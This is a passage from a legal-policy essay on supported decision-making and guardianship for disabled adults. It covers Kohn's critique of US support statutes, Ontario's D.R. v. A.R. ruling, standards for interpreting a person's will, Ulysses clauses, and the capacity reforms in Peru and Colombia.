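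A bank clerk who doubts that a customer understands a withdrawal may refuse to process it, and the customer then has neither the lawyer nor the hearing that a guardianship petition would bring. The Committee says states must prevent private persons from interfering with legal capacity, and urges them to combat both informal and formal substitute decision-making.

Benefit agencies can also give someone else control of a person's benefits. In the United States, the Social Security Administration can pay them to a "representative payee", and the Department of Veterans Affairs has a similar programme. Kohn notes that these programmes have fallen behind guardianship law. State laws increasingly direct guardians to make the decision the person would have made, while the federal programmes still allow decisions that follow the person's wishes less closely. Someone whose only income is a disability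 benefit could therefore have less say over it than they would under a modern guardianship.

A trust can limit a disabled person's control over money in much the same way as guardianship. Suppose a father leaves $200,000 to a trustee, to spend on his disabled daughter as the trustee thinks best. She keeps her full legal capacity, but if she wants a car and the trustee refuses, she usually cannot make him buy it. Families often have good reasons for these trusts, such as keeping an inheritance from disqualifying someone from means-tested benefits. The father was also free to leave her nothing, so it is hard to argue that she has been deprived of property. Still, a country could abolish guardianship and leave many disabled people dependent on trustees for anything beyond everyday purchases.

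### Kohn's case against the statutes

According to Kohn, most American laws on support agreements do little for disabled people and may leave them worse off. She points out that people could always ask others for help with decisions, and would have had a constitutional claim against any state that tried to stop them. The new rights mostly go to supporters and third parties. In most states with such laws, the only right the statute itself gives the supported person is to have the supporter keep their information confidential.

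She also argues that the statutes restrict people. In Alaska, a person must end an agreement before two witnesses or have the termination notarised, and the supporter must receive notice. Indiana, Louisiana and Rhode Island require written termination. Someone who needs help with paperwork may therefore need help to dismiss their supporter, although the Committee says that people must be free to end support at any time.

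Another concern is abuse. Alaska, Delaware and Nevada let a supporter enforce the person's decision without involving the person again. Kohn imagines a supporter who dislikes the supported man's best friend. After a quarrel, the man says he never wants to see the friend again. The supporter blocks the friend's number and tells the friend to stay away, so the two can't make up as they otherwise might.

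The same power would be less dangerous in Irene's house sale, because the deed needs her signature. It could do more harm with a bank transfer. Paul might tell the bank that his mother has decided to lend him $30,000, and the bank would have good reason not to ask questions if the law required it to rely on the agreement and protected it for doing so.

Kohn compares support agreements with the durable power of attorney, which people have abused so often that lawyers call it a "license to steal". A person must have capacity to sign a power of attorney, and whoever holds it has fiduciary duties. She writes that support agreements have no capacity requirement and, in most states, no fiduciary duty.

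Guardianship also permits exploitation. A guardian with power over property can sell Irene's house without her signature, whereas Paul has to get her to sign. Kohn accepts that guardians sometimes exploit or abuse the people in their care, and that courts impose guardianship on people who do not need it. In 1987, a congressional committee subtitled its report on abuses in guardianship "A National Disgrace".

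The evidence Kohn cites does not show which arrangement leads to more theft. In 2018 the US Senate's committee on ageing found that few states could report accurate or detailed data on guardianship. Research on supported decision-making consisted of a handful of pilot studies when Kohn wrote, and her case rests mainly on what the statutes allow. She complains that advocates compare guardianship as courts practise it with supported decision-making as it ought to work. She risks the opposite mistake when she compares the weak safeguards in support statutes with the checks that guardianship laws require, because those laws do not always work as written. Kohn herself reports that plenary guardianship seems to be much more common than limited guardianship in the United States, although it is almost never legally appropriate.

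Guardianship has a procedure for removing a guardian who does the job badly. Hull & Hull's *When a Guardian Falls Short* (2026) describes the Ontario case of *Whitmore v. Belec*, in which a court had appointed a woman in 2021 as guardian of her disabled sister's property and personal care. After concerns arose about her work, the province's Public Guardian and Trustee asked the court to let it replace her. If a supporter misuses a support agreement, it may be less clear who should step in.

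Kohn wants states to encourage support without giving supporters legal status. Courts could not take decisions away from anyone who can make them with help, and public bodies would make that help easier to find. This would give Paul no new power, but it would do little for a person whose bank refuses to cooperate.

### Registers, monitors and the freedom to make a bad deal

Different safeguards would catch different kinds of wrongdoing by Paul. A register of support agreements would let the couple confirm that he is still Irene's supporter. This would meet the Committee's demand for a way to verify a supporter's identity and stop a dismissed supporter from using an old copy of the agreement. The register would not reveal that Paul had hidden the higher offer. If anybody could search it, fraudsters might also use it to find people who need help with money.

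A monitor like the one Bach and Kerzner proposed could do more about the hidden offer, for instance by seeing Irene without Paul, asking why she is selling, and phoning the estate agent. A second supporter could do much the same, and Kohn notes that having several supporters makes a person less isolated and so harder to exploit. Both safeguards depend on finding another suitable person, which is difficult for people who struggled to find one supporter.

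Regular financial reports from Paul are useful if he handles his mother's money. If he only explains offers and sits beside her at the bank, he has little to report, and the paperwork may discourage him from helping. A sensible rule would therefore require reports only from supporters with access to the person's funds. The Committee warns that support systems should not "over-regulate the lives" of disabled people.

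Conflict-of-interest rules need similar care. Paul probably expects to inherit from Irene. A law that disqualified every supporter who expected to inherit would exclude most close relatives, who are often the people she trusts most. A narrower rule could bar him from supporting her with any decision he stands to gain from, such as a sale or loan to him. She would then need someone else's help with those decisions.

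Complaints systems depend on people reporting abuse, but Kohn cites research showing that people with cognitive disabilities underreport it even when they have someone to tell. Indiana, Rhode Island and Texas therefore require others who know of the agreement to report suspected abuse. Glen calls such duties "a sort of built-in monitoring function". Kohn counts them as another restriction, because Irene can no longer be sure of speaking in confidence to her doctor, lawyer or priest. Ireland's reformed law also provides for a public agency to supervise support arrangements.

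Any of these safeguards could become a way to stop decisions that other people think foolish. Suppose Irene rejects both offers and sells to a former neighbour's daughter for $300,000, because she wants a family she knows to have the house. Other owners may do this without giving a reason. The low price is a good reason for a monitor to ask whether anyone pressed her to sell. If she gives the same reason when Paul is out of the room, and nobody has deceived her, the price alone should not block the sale. Treating the price as proof that she cannot decide would apply the outcome test that the Committee rejects.

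Ontario's courts recognise in principle the freedom to make foolish decisions. Mondaq's *Making Foolish Decisions Does Not Mean the Person Lacks Capacity* describes *James v. James* (2024), in which Jennifer again applied for guardianship of Carol. The court had to consider whether Carol lacked capacity and whether somebody had unduly influenced her. The judge relied on earlier rulings that courts must presume people capable and restrict their decisions as little as possible.

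### D.R. v. A.R.

In *D.R. v. A.R.* (2026), an Ontario court had to balance freedom and protection for a wealthy widow. The facts here come from *When Guardianship Isn't the Answer* (2026), an account by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault that Mondaq republished. A.R. and her husband had made a fortune from property development and an import, wholesale and retail business. When he died in October 2024, she inherited everything. She owned two homes in Toronto, property in Florida and Israel, and company shares worth tens of millions of dollars. She also owned JD Inc., whose main asset was a New Jersey court judgment for tens of millions more.

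*Assisted Decision-Making Under the SDA and Thoughts on Legal Counsel's Role* (Bechai, 2026) describes A.R., who knew little about the businesses because her husband had mostly run them. The couple had five children and a long history of family conflict. A.R. began withdrawing large amounts of cash and forgetting decisions she had made. The day before her husband died, she gave one of their sons full control of JD Inc. and its litigation documents.

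In 2014 A.R. had signed a power of attorney naming three people to act for her: a tax adviser, one of her children and that child's spouse. The three believed the transfer to her son broke the settlement of an earlier family dispute, and they went to court to have certain transactions declared invalid. The commercial court decided it first had to know whether A.R. had capacity, and sent that question to the judges who handle estates. The three applied to those judges for a guardian of her property. A.R. opposed the application and also wanted to revoke their power of attorney.

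Doctors assessed her three times:

- In December 2024 a doctor found her "clearly incapable of managing her own property" and "extremely vulnerable to influence". But she had insight into her situation and knew that she needed independent legal and financial advice.
- In April 2025 the same doctor reached the same conclusion.
- In August 2025 a second doctor found that she was generally aware of what she owned and what it was worth, and that she recognised her need for help with such large and complex assets.

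Both doctors thought she was open to undue influence and financial abuse without help with complex decisions. The assessors also generally agreed that, with help, she could take in, retain and explain the information she needed. They found her capable of instructing a lawyer and revoking the power of attorney.

Under Ontario's Substitute Decisions Act, a court may not appoint a guardian of property if a less restrictive course would meet the need without a finding of incapacity. Justice Dietrich held that needing assistance was different from being incapable, and dismissed the application.

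The judge did not order any particular support. All About Estates' *Mild Cognitive Impairment and Supported Decision-Making*, by the psychiatrist Richard Shulman, quotes the judge as treating a new power of attorney as an option for A.R., who could choose people she trusted to help her "make, plan, and carry out legal and financial decisions". An attorney for property can also act in the person's name, so this option carries the risk of abuse that Kohn describes, and A.R. could even appoint the son who had gained control of JD Inc.

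Another Ontario judge had reasoned similarly about a woman already under guardianship. Hull & Hull's *The Price of Liberty is Eternal Vigilance* (2025) describes *Francois v. Francois*, in which the woman asked to change her guardian. The judge observed that if she could choose who should manage her property, she might also be able to grant a power of attorney, which could make guardianship unnecessary.

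Ontario has no statute that formally recognises supported decision-making, so *D.R. v. A.R.* comes close to what Kohn recommends. The court refused to take decisions away from someone who could make them with help, and gave no helper a special legal status. The judge still applied a functional test, which the Committee would reject, but she applied it to A.R.'s ability to decide with assistance. In *Re Koch* (1997), an Ontario court had already held that a person has capacity if she can carry out her decisions with other people's help.

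People without money may find this result harder to obtain. A.R. could pay for lawyers, accountants and a contested court case. Somebody with a small pension and no reliable relatives might understand her affairs just as well with help, but have nobody to provide it. Under the Act, a judge considers whether her need can be met in a less restrictive way, and could find that it cannot.

The ruling also leaves banks and advisers with difficult judgments about clients' capacity. Bechai writes that Ontario treated people as either capable or incapable of managing property, and that until recently the law had not seemed to recognise anything in between. In a comment on the All About Estates article, a money manager asked where the line now falls. He wrote that a client might be able to request a small withdrawal but not to set up a trust and move a large sum into it.

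Shulman suggests looking at whether the person can identify their own need for support, as A.R. did. This would be a practical criterion for a bank, but it could penalise people who want to manage alone, and the Committee says that anyone may refuse support. If A.R. had insisted that she needed no advice about JD Inc., Shulman's criterion would have counted against her.

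## When a person's will is unknown or divided

Support arrangements usually depend on a person being able to communicate what they want, as A.R., the widow in the Ontario case, could to a judge. Some people express no wishes, or express them in ways that hardly anyone understands. Others want things that contradict what they wanted before. A woman with dementia may ask for food she refused all her life, and a man in a manic episode may give away money he spent years saving. Paragraph 21 of the Committee's General Comment No. 1 provides a rule for people whose wishes nobody can establish, but the Committee has no explicit rule for wishes that conflict.

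### How to interpret a person's will

Paragraph 21 applies when people have made "significant efforts" but still cannot determine what somebody wants. The Committee says they must then follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences", not the person's best interests. The paragraph does not specify what evidence counts, who should interpret it or who settles a disagreement.

The rest of the general comment and later writing on it suggest a procedure:

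1. Try every way of asking the person, including unusual forms of communication. If the decision can safely wait until they can answer, wait.
2. Look for instructions they gave in advance.
3. If there are none, collect evidence of what they care about, such as their beliefs, habits and past choices, and how they react now.
4. Choose the option that best fits this evidence, and be ready to explain why.
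5. Let other people challenge the choice, and change it if the person begins to show that they want something else.

The obvious interpreters are supporters the person has already chosen, along with relatives, friends and care workers who know them well. If there are none, someone else has to find an interpreter. In Bach and Kerzner's scheme, for example, a tribunal can appoint a facilitator. The Committee asks states to create a procedure for challenging supporters, and a cousin or nurse who disagrees with an interpreter could use it.

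*Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* (Skowron, 2019) traces the phrase in its title to a submission from the Canadian Association for Community Living. The association accepted that nobody can always interpret a person's will with certainty, but argued that some interpretations are always better than others.

Skowron also finds it puzzling that the Committee tells people to interpret a person's will when they have tried and failed to find out what it is. One solution, which he draws from work by Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn, is to separate what a person wants in a particular matter from what they care about in general. A family may not know whether an unconscious woman would accept a feeding tube, but they may know that she dreaded hospitals or that she fought hard to survive two earlier illnesses.

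People interpret each other like this all the time. "Do whatever you like" may express trust when a manager says it to an employee, but a feeling of having no choice when a frightened patient says it to a nurse. For this reason, Skowron reads paragraph 21 as requiring people to continue this everyday practice even when it becomes very difficult, rather than as a special procedure for when everything else has failed.

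### A man nobody knows

An ambulance brings an unconscious man to hospital after a road accident. He has no papers and nobody comes to look for him. The surgeons can save his life only by amputating his leg, and they have to decide within the hour.

The surgeons have no instructions, friends or habits to go on. They could assume that he wants what most people would want, but that would be a guess about people in general, not an interpretation of his will. The Australian Law Reform Commission proposed a different default. Its main principle, as McSherry quotes it, is that a person's "will, preferences and rights" must direct decisions. Where nobody can discover the person's will or preferences, their rights can still direct the decision, and this man's right to life favours the operation.

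A doctor who followed the man's best interests would also operate. Critics who call best interpretation a new name for the best-interests standard are therefore right about the result in this case. The surgeons decide, and the man takes no part. Because the Committee opposes consent by substitute decision-makers, it is unclear who may authorise his care if he stays unconscious for months. The doctrine of necessity might cover the amputation but fits long-term care less well.

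The standards can lead to different results once somebody learns more about him. Suppose the police find his sister on the third day, and she says he has refused blood transfusions for 30 years because of his religion. Under best interpretation, his doctors should stop giving him blood, even if they think he will die without it.

### Best interests and substituted judgment

Best interpretation has two older alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines the best interests standard as one under which the decision-maker asks "what, in general, would be good for the patient". Traditionally this meant things that almost everyone values, such as freedom from pain, because courts and doctors used the standard mainly when they knew little about the patient's own values. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker tries to make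 the decision the patient would have made if competent.

| Standard | What does the decision-maker ask? | How much do the person's present wishes count? |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests, traditional form | What would be good for this person? | Little, unless following them would be good for the person |
| Best interests under the English Mental Capacity Act | What would be best, considering the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values? | They are one factor among several |
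| Substituted judgment | What would this person choose if competent? | They are at most a clue to that choice |
| Best interpretation | What do this person's will and preferences favour? | They are direct evidence of what the person wants |

English law has moved some way towards the person's own view. According to *Freedom isn't free* (2026), medical opinion used to determine best interests, with little regard for what the patient thought, whereas the Mental Capacity Act covers both past and present wishes. But the same paper notes that "best interests" is deliberately under-specified. *Is Mental Capacity Law Law?* (2025) says the Act's official notes describe best interests as an objective test, not substituted judgment. It argues that the Act gives judges so little direction that it comes close to telling them to do whatever seems best.

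A judge can therefore consider a person's wishes and still overrule them. *The relationship between capacity and credibility* (2025) argues that when best interests decisions follow the person's wishes, clinicians often agree with those wishes anyway. If that is right, the wishes may have had little influence on the outcome. Donnelly, in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, argues for a stronger legislative commitment to will and preferences, but Keown (2021), in *In Their “Best Interests”*, objects that the Act already values people's preferences above their lives.

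Best interpretation is still substitution in the sense that someone else makes the choice. But that person must follow a different rule, which changes what a relative can complain about. If a sister proves that her brother would have refused a blood transfusion, that settles the matter under best interpretation, whereas under the English Act it is one more factor for the judge to consider.

*Mental health law and the UN Convention* (Szmukler, Daw and Callard, 2014) argues that if others act on a person's will and preferences, the decision is "in an important sense" not a substituted one. This seems too generous, because whoever interprets those preferences can be wrong and an unconscious person cannot correct them. The claim also conflicts with the Committee's definition, because if a court chooses the interpreter, the arrangement has one of the three characteristics of substitute decision-making,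 however faithfully the interpreter follows the evidence.

### Signals that two people can read

Suppose a woman has had profound disabilities since birth and has always lived with her parents. Only her sister and one care worker can interpret her eye movements. The council offers her a room in a shared house with a swimming pool nearby. Her sister says the woman wants to move, but the care worker says she is frightened.

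Substituted judgment is no help here, because nobody can know what she would choose if she were competent. She has never made a decision that a court would have regarded as competent. A best interpretation of her will and preferences can start from how she reacts to water, strangers and noise. A tribunal could send her to the house several times, film the visits and ask her sister and the care worker separately what they saw. It should also ask what interest each has in the outcome, since the sister may be exhausted and the care worker may lose a job.

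Skowron warns that the most accurate interpretation may not be the best one. The process of interpretation changes people. Before the visits, the woman may have had no view of the house. If her sister takes her swimming for the first time and she loves it, she has a new preference. If staff ignore her signals for years, she may stop making them. An observer could then accurately report that she shows no interest in anything, but the report would leave out the neglect that caused this.

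Skowron therefore proposes judging the process by whether it respects the rights in the Convention, as well as by its accuracy. Offering her a new activity respects those rights, but wearing down her confidence does not. This approach risks letting the interpreter's idea of a good life back in. The Convention includes a right to live in the community, for example, and an enthusiastic official might use it to move her to the shared house against her wishes. Skowron's approach is more convincing as a rule about how to treat her while finding out what she wants than as a reason to override the preferences she shows.

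Bartlett (2019) argues in *Will and preferences in the overall CRPD project* that decision-making is relevant only if there are options to choose between. The Committee likewise says that disabled people must have opportunities to develop their will and preferences as well as express them. If the council will pay only for the shared house, the woman cannot get a flat with her sister, however well others interpret her signals.

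### A vegetarian who asks for bacon

Joan, another fictional example, was a vegetarian for 50 years. She now has dementia and lives in a care home, where she takes bacon from other residents' plates and eats it with obvious pleasure. Her daughter wants the staff to stop her, but the staff would like to serve her bacon of her own.

Under substituted judgment, Joan should not have the bacon, because she would have refused it before she became ill. The Committee says that others must respect disabled people's decisions "at all times", which suggests she should have it. Best interpretation does not settle the matter by itself, because both what she wants now and what she believed for 50 years are evidence of her will.

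A written instruction never to feed her meat might not settle the question either. The Committee discusses advance planning for times when people may be unable to communicate, but Joan is saying that she wants bacon.

The same conflict can arise over life-saving treatment. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed happy, and imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing such treatment if she developed the disease. He thought others should follow the document, both to respect her autonomy and because doing so would be in her best interests. Critics find it hard to accept that doctors should let a contented woman die of a treatable infection because of what she wrote years ago.

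Some ethicists ask how the person can continue, as nearly as possible, the kind of life she found worth living, rather than what she would decide if competent. This helps if a patient's old values and present pleasures are compatible, as when a former gardener is happiest outdoors, but it does not help much with Joan, whose vegetarianism was part of the life she valued.

The psychiatrist George Szmukler generally gives priority to people's settled values, but he makes an exception for some people with dementia. He thinks someone with an irreversible condition is arguably no longer the same person who held those values, and he would decide each case separately with people who care about the individual's well-being.

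The stakes also seem to matter. Joan is the one who would go without something she enjoys, and giving her bacon does not prevent anyone from reconsidering tomorrow. The case for holding her to her earlier values is stronger if she suddenly wants to give her house to a visitor she met last week.

### Szmukler on mania

Daniel, a bus driver, has spent 12 years saving £40,000 for his daughter's education. During a manic episode, he sleeps two hours a night and believes he is about to become very rich. He tells his bank to send all the money to people he met online that week. He refuses his brother's offer to talk it through.

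Article 12(4) does not define "will" or "preferences". In a 2019 article, Szmukler proposed that they mean different things. A preference is a current desire or inclination, however strong. A person's will consists of beliefs, values and commitments that are deeply held, reasonably stable and coherent with one another. The two usually agree. When they conflict over a serious decision, others should generally follow the person's will.

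Daniel's preference is to send the money, but his will, as 12 years of saving show, is to pay for his daughter's education. Szmukler's approach would therefore support stopping the transfer. It could support allowing an unusually large donation by a manic man who has given a tenth of his wages to his church for 30 years, because that gift fits his settled values. Szmukler thinks the case for intervention is stronger the more the preference threatens the person's will, so nobody should stop Daniel from giving £20 to a busker.

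Szmukler and Bach (2015), in *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections*, apply similar reasoning to psychiatric treatment. If a person has difficulty with a decision that could have serious consequences, others should first ask what the person's will and preferences are, and then whether the decision is consistent with them. Outside a medical emergency, Szmukler and Bach would allow treatment without consent only if the person is not acting independently, is suffering significant harm, and every effort to support them has failed. Those who intervene must then help the person recover the ability to decide.

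Money is easier to protect than health in one respect, because a bank can often wait, and waiting doesn't require injecting Daniel with anything. If the bank holds his transfer for two weeks and he still wants to make the gift after he has recovered, the recipients have lost very little.

On the Committee's reading, however, Daniel keeps his full legal capacity throughout, including the freedom to make mistakes. The Committee offers no clear way to stop the payment unless the people online deceived or manipulated him. Some people who have recovered from a manic episode ask why nobody stopped them.

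### Objections to separating will from preference

Szmukler's distinction works well for Daniel because his savings are good evidence of his will. It is harder to apply to two patients whom a German psychiatrist described in a reply to Szmukler. One is a severely depressed man who believes he is the devil and must die to save the world. The other is a woman with life-threatening anorexia who has shown for years that eating as little as possible is her highest value.

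The psychiatrist argued that one can call their wishes mere preferences only by relying on the concept of mental illness or assuming that everyone really wants to live in good health. The Committee would reject both grounds. The woman is the harder case for Szmukler because her wish is stable and fits the rest of her life. He accepts that a person's will can change during a long psychosis if the new values are stable and coherent, but adds that they should correspond reasonably well with the real world. That condition allows others to judge the person's beliefs themselves, as well as whether they are consistent with each other.

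Judges in England have recently tended to rule that forcing treatment on women with anorexia is not in the women's best interests, according to *The relationship between capacity and credibility*. But the article warns that these rulings do not necessarily reflect how complex the women's views are. A person can want both to recover and to avoid food, and a court that must identify one true will may miss this.

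Another difficulty is that Szmukler's approach is still a test of decision-making, since he thinks a serious conflict between will and preference undermines a person's capacity to decide about treatment. Studies have found that independent assessors agree closely when they use standard capacity tests, but those tests mostly concern understanding and reasoning. Assessors who agree about whether Daniel understands a bank transfer may still disagree about what he values most.

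Szmukler wants the test to apply to everybody, whatever the cause of their difficulty. But, as with functional tests, people with a known disability are more likely to face it, because others are already watching them for signs of illness.

Who interprets a person's wishes also matters. Bartlett thinks Szmukler is closer to the Committee than he seems, since Szmukler would give wishes more influence the clearer and more reliable they are. Bartlett is less sure that psychiatrists should make this judgment, because they have long been central to a system that manages disabled people. He doubts that the profession is ready to give up that role.

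German writers use different terms for a similar conflict. *The combined supported decision making model* explains that "natural will" means the wishes of someone who currently cannot consent, such as a patient with psychotic mania who refuses to go to hospital. It can conflict with the will the patient stated in advance, or with their "presumed will", the decision they would most likely make if they could consent. Presumed will is very close to substituted judgment, as is Szmukler's approach when he relies on Daniel's past to overrule him.

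Recent writers still disagree about what should follow. *Insanity, Disability and Responsibility* (2024) argues "with great caution" that an altered mental state may sometimes justify intervention, but never a violent or degrading one. Gather and Scholten (2024), in *Aligning the “single law” proposal to the CRPD standard*, agree that it is discriminatory to allow compulsory treatment because somebody has a disorder and poses a risk. *Held but not healed* (2026) objects that when clinicians and courts set consent aside and use best interests, their idea of safety replaces the patient's own.

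*Reframing involuntary treatment as a sentinel event* (2026) proposes that hospitals class compulsory treatment as a sentinel event, a serious incident that should lead to an investigation. This would not settle whether compulsory treatment can ever be right, but hospitals would have to examine how it came about, including whether anyone had offered support early enough.

### Instructions to a later self

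Daniel could have made the decision easier by writing an advance directive while he was well. An advance directive is a statement of what a person wants to happen in future circumstances. In a Ulysses clause, the person also instructs others to follow the directive even if he or she objects when the time comes. The clause is named after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore his pleas to be released.

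The Committee wants the text of the directive to determine when it takes effect and when it ends, rather than a capacity assessment. Daniel might write: "If I sleep less than four hours a night for three nights, and my brother and my friend Mei both think I am becoming manic, hold any payment over £500 for 14 days, even if I object."

This avoids a formal capacity assessment, and Daniel has chosen the people who decide whether the conditions are met. But his brother and Mei still have to assess his state of mind. He could avoid that by making the hold depend only on his sleep, but then a bad cold might trigger it. The Committee's rule gives the person control over the assessment but doesn't always eliminate it.

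It is harder to say whether Daniel can cancel the instruction on the second day. The Committee's rule about the text suggests that he cannot, but its rules on ending support and on respecting decisions in a crisis suggest that he can. If he can cancel whenever he likes, the Ulysses clause fails exactly when he needs it, but if he cannot, his bank is refusing to follow his present decision.

There is a good argument for letting the clause bind Daniel on decisions about money. Anybody can put their savings into a fixed-term account, and the bank may then refuse to release the money early. Daniel's self-imposed 14-day hold is similar. Binding him on medical treatment is harder to justify, because patients can normally change their minds until the treatment begins. The Committee also requires the person's free and informed consent to any decision about their physical or mental integrity.

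Two World Health Organization staff members, replying to Szmukler in their own names, accepted Ulysses clauses as an option for people who want compulsory treatment in a crisis. They advised consulting the person's support network if the person's written instructions differ from their present wishes. Mei might know, for example, that Daniel had changed his mind about the clause months before he became ill.

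A clause like Daniel's is also written on the assumption that the person will recover. In a month he can thank his brother, or complain and revoke the directive. Joan will not recover from dementia, so if she had written a clause against eating meat, it could bind her for the rest of her life without her ever regaining the capacity to reconsider it. This is a reason to give such clauses less force in dementia, especially when the person seems happy to ignore them.

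### The Essex presumption

*The Essex Autonomy Project Three Jurisdictions Report* (Martin, Michalowski and colleagues, 2016) proposed a compromise for the capacity laws of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Anyone with authority to decide for another person would start from a presumption that they must give effect to that person's will and preferences, as far as they can reasonably determine them. They would not have to do anything impossible or criminal.

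The presumption is rebuttable, so a decision-maker can sometimes depart from it. According to the report's executive summary, reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Essex Autonomy Project Three Jurisdictions CRPD report just published*, acting against a person's known wishes must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect the full range of their "rights, freedoms and interests".

Under this rule, Joan would probably get her bacon, because it would be hard to show that denying it to her was necessary to protect her. A short hold on Daniel's transfer might be proportionate, but giving someone control of his money for years would not be. The rule does not help the unconscious man until his sister arrives, because the surgeons have no way to find out his wishes before then.

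The Committee would object that the presumption still lets one adult overrule another. The word "interests" might also let decision-makers return to a best-interests standard whenever they feel strongly enough. Much depends on how strictly courts apply the conditions. But the proposal would at least require anyone who wanted to override Daniel's wishes to explain why, instead of requiring him to prove that his wishes deserve respect.

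The report also calls for a legal duty to take all practicable steps to find out what a disabled person wants, and for the law to specify who must do this. If support does not enable someone to act for themselves, an independent advocate should work out their will and preferences as far as possible and present them to the decision-maker. For the woman with the eye movements, this would mean paying someone to spend enough time with her to become a third person who could read her signals. The report therefore recommends that governments fund enough advocacy for everyone who needs it.

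## Peru, Colombia and Spain: laws that ended declarations of incapacity

The Essex proposal would make it harder to overrule people who fail a capacity test, but it would keep the test. Peru (2018), Colombia (2019) and Spain (2021) have gone further and abolished the court rulings that declared disabled adults legally incapable. In all three countries, an adult can now appoint supporters before a notary. A judge can also appoint a supporter for somebody who has not asked for one, and the laws differ most on when a judge may do this.

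### Peru's decree

Peru's government amended the Civil Code through Legislative Decree 1384 in September 2018, ten years after the Convention took effect there. The decree ended interdiction (Peru's form of guardianship) on grounds of disability and introduced a system of "supports and safeguards", according to the government's *Anexo de la R.M. N° 373-2024* (2024). A year later, the Ministerio de la Mujer y Poblaciones Vulnerables' regulation, *Decreto Supremo N° 016-2019-MIMP* (2019), set out the details.

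In Peru, a person who wants a supporter applies to a judge or a notary. The procedural rules, quoted in a Cusco court decision published by LP Derecho (2024), require the application to name the supporters, specify the legal acts they will help with and state how long the arrangement will last. A farmer could, for example, name his cousin to support him in selling one field over the next six months.

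Anybody can ask a judge to choose a supporter for a person in a coma who had not already chosen one, or for a disabled person who cannot express their will. A supporter can represent the person only if the person has expressly agreed or, in these exceptional cases, if the judge allows it. Lescano Feria writes in an article on the decree that supports never replace the person's will, which is true of the farmer's cousin but harder to say of somebody who signs papers for a patient in a coma.

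People already under interdiction can ask a court to restore their legal capacity. Poder Judicial's *Resolución Administrativa N° 451-2025-P-CSJLL-PJ* (2025) records that in April 2025 the judiciary approved online forms for these requests and for requests to designate supporters. The approval came more than six years after the decree, which suggests that some people were still under the old orders.

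Congress had to check the decree because the government had issued it under delegated powers. A congressional working group concluded unanimously in December 2021 that the decree met the constitutional requirements, according to the Comisión de Constitución y Reglamento's *Dictamen recaído en el Decreto Legislativo 1384*.

Peruvian lawyers disagree about what has gone wrong since the reform. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho (2023), in *La capacidad jurídica en la jurisprudencia peruana*, examine court decisions that restored capacity or designated support. They hypothesize that the change was only apparent, because in practice other people still made decisions in the disabled person's place. Duran Vivanco (2020), a judge in Lima, supports equal legal capacity but argues in *¿Realmente el sistema de apoyos y salvaguardias implementado en el Código Civil* that the reform exposes people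 who lack discernment to abuse.

Both could be right about different people. A judge might let a mother decide everything for an adult son who rarely speaks, while nobody checks whether a confused widower understands that he is selling his house. *Un modelo para armar* lists the scope of safeguards and the rules on civil liability among the problems Peru still has to solve.

### Colombia's Law 1996

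Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1996 de 2019* (2019), usually called Law 1996, presumes that every disabled adult has legal capacity. It forbids new interdiction proceedings and bars anyone from requiring an interdiction order for a public or private procedure. A pension fund therefore cannot require a family to have their son declared incapable before paying him.

The old orders stayed in force after the law passed, and people under interdiction regain full legal capacity only once a judge has reviewed their case and the ruling is final. The law gave family judges 36 months to summon them and their guardians, starting when its chapter on judicial support took effect. That date was 26 August 2021, according to a Bogotá family court's order in Juzgado Diecinueve de Familia's *Proceso No. 11001-31-10-019-2020-00614-00* (2021), so the period ended in August 2024.

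At the review, the judge decides whether the person needs court-appointed support. If the judge receives several assessments of the person's needs, the one most favourable to their autonomy takes priority. The judge must issue the ruling in easy-to-read language and tell the civil registry to cancel the old order.

The law does not specify what happens if a judge misses the deadline. As worded, it leaves a person whose case no judge has reviewed without full legal capacity. The law also sets deadlines for training notaries, conciliators and judges, but does not require anyone to publish the number of support agreements signed or old orders reviewed. Without those figures, it is difficult to tell how far the reform has been carried out in practice.

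An adult who wants formal support can sign an agreement before a notary or an authorised conciliator. The notary must first interview the person without the supporters present, check that the agreement reflects what the person wants, and provide any adjustments they need to communicate. The notary must also explain to the supporters what their duties are. An agreement covers specified legal acts and lasts at most five years. The person can end it at any time without the supporters' consent, but must do so before a notary or conciliator.

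In Colombia, if someone needs support but has no trusted person to appoint, a family judge must designate a "personal defender" from the Defensoría del Pueblo, the public ombudsman's office. Public bodies must assess people's support needs free of charge, but the assessing body does not have to supply the support.

A judge can appoint supporters at the person's own request. Anyone else can request this only if the person is "absolutely" unable to express their will and preferences by any possible means, and if their inability to exercise their legal capacity means a third party could violate or threaten their rights. These conditions are much narrower than a functional test. A man who clearly says he wants to give his savings to a stranger does not meet the first condition, however poorly he understands the gift.

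Court-appointed supporters may act in the person's name only with the person's express mandate or the judge's authorisation. To get authorisation, they must show that the person cannot express their will at all and that the act reflects the best interpretation of that will. They must also report to the person and the judge every year on the support they gave, why they gave it that way, and whether the person still trusts them.

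Law 1996 also allows a Ulysses clause in an advance directive, and others can disregard the clause only in decisions about health. Daniel, the bus driver with mania, could therefore use one for his bank account. The bank would probably have to comply, because a directive binds third parties when it requires them to refrain from something lawful, such as making a payment. The clause would protect Daniel from a rash phone call to the bank, but it might not stop him if he were determined, because he could still revoke it during an episode by returning to the notary.

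### Borrowing money without the agreed supporter

Article 19 of Law 1996 makes the use of agreed support a condition of validity. If people carry out an act covered by their agreement without using the support, a court can annul the act ("relative nullity"), much as in Yukon. Article 39 applies the same rule to court-ordered support.

Suppose Marta, a fruit seller in Cali, signs an agreement naming her brother Luis as her supporter for loans. A year later they quarrel, and she borrows money for a new stall without telling him. The loan could be annulled even though she fully understood it. Before she signed the agreement, she could have borrowed alone without this risk.

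The rule has a reasonable defence. Marta chose Luis, chose which acts to include, and can end the agreement without his consent. The law also lets her disregard his advice, so he has to be involved but cannot veto the loan. Companies often require two signatures on a cheque, and nobody thinks this makes the directors incapable. The rule may also help her if a lender deliberately approaches her when Luis is away.

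Still, the rule limits her legal capacity. If Luis refuses to come to the bank, Marta must get an appointment with a notary or conciliator before she can borrow safely. The Committee holds that a person may refuse support at any time, but Article 19 puts people who refuse it at a disadvantage. The rule also gives people who value their independence a reason not to sign an agreement. A better rule would let Marta decide, when she signs the agreement, whether acting without Luis should affect her contracts.

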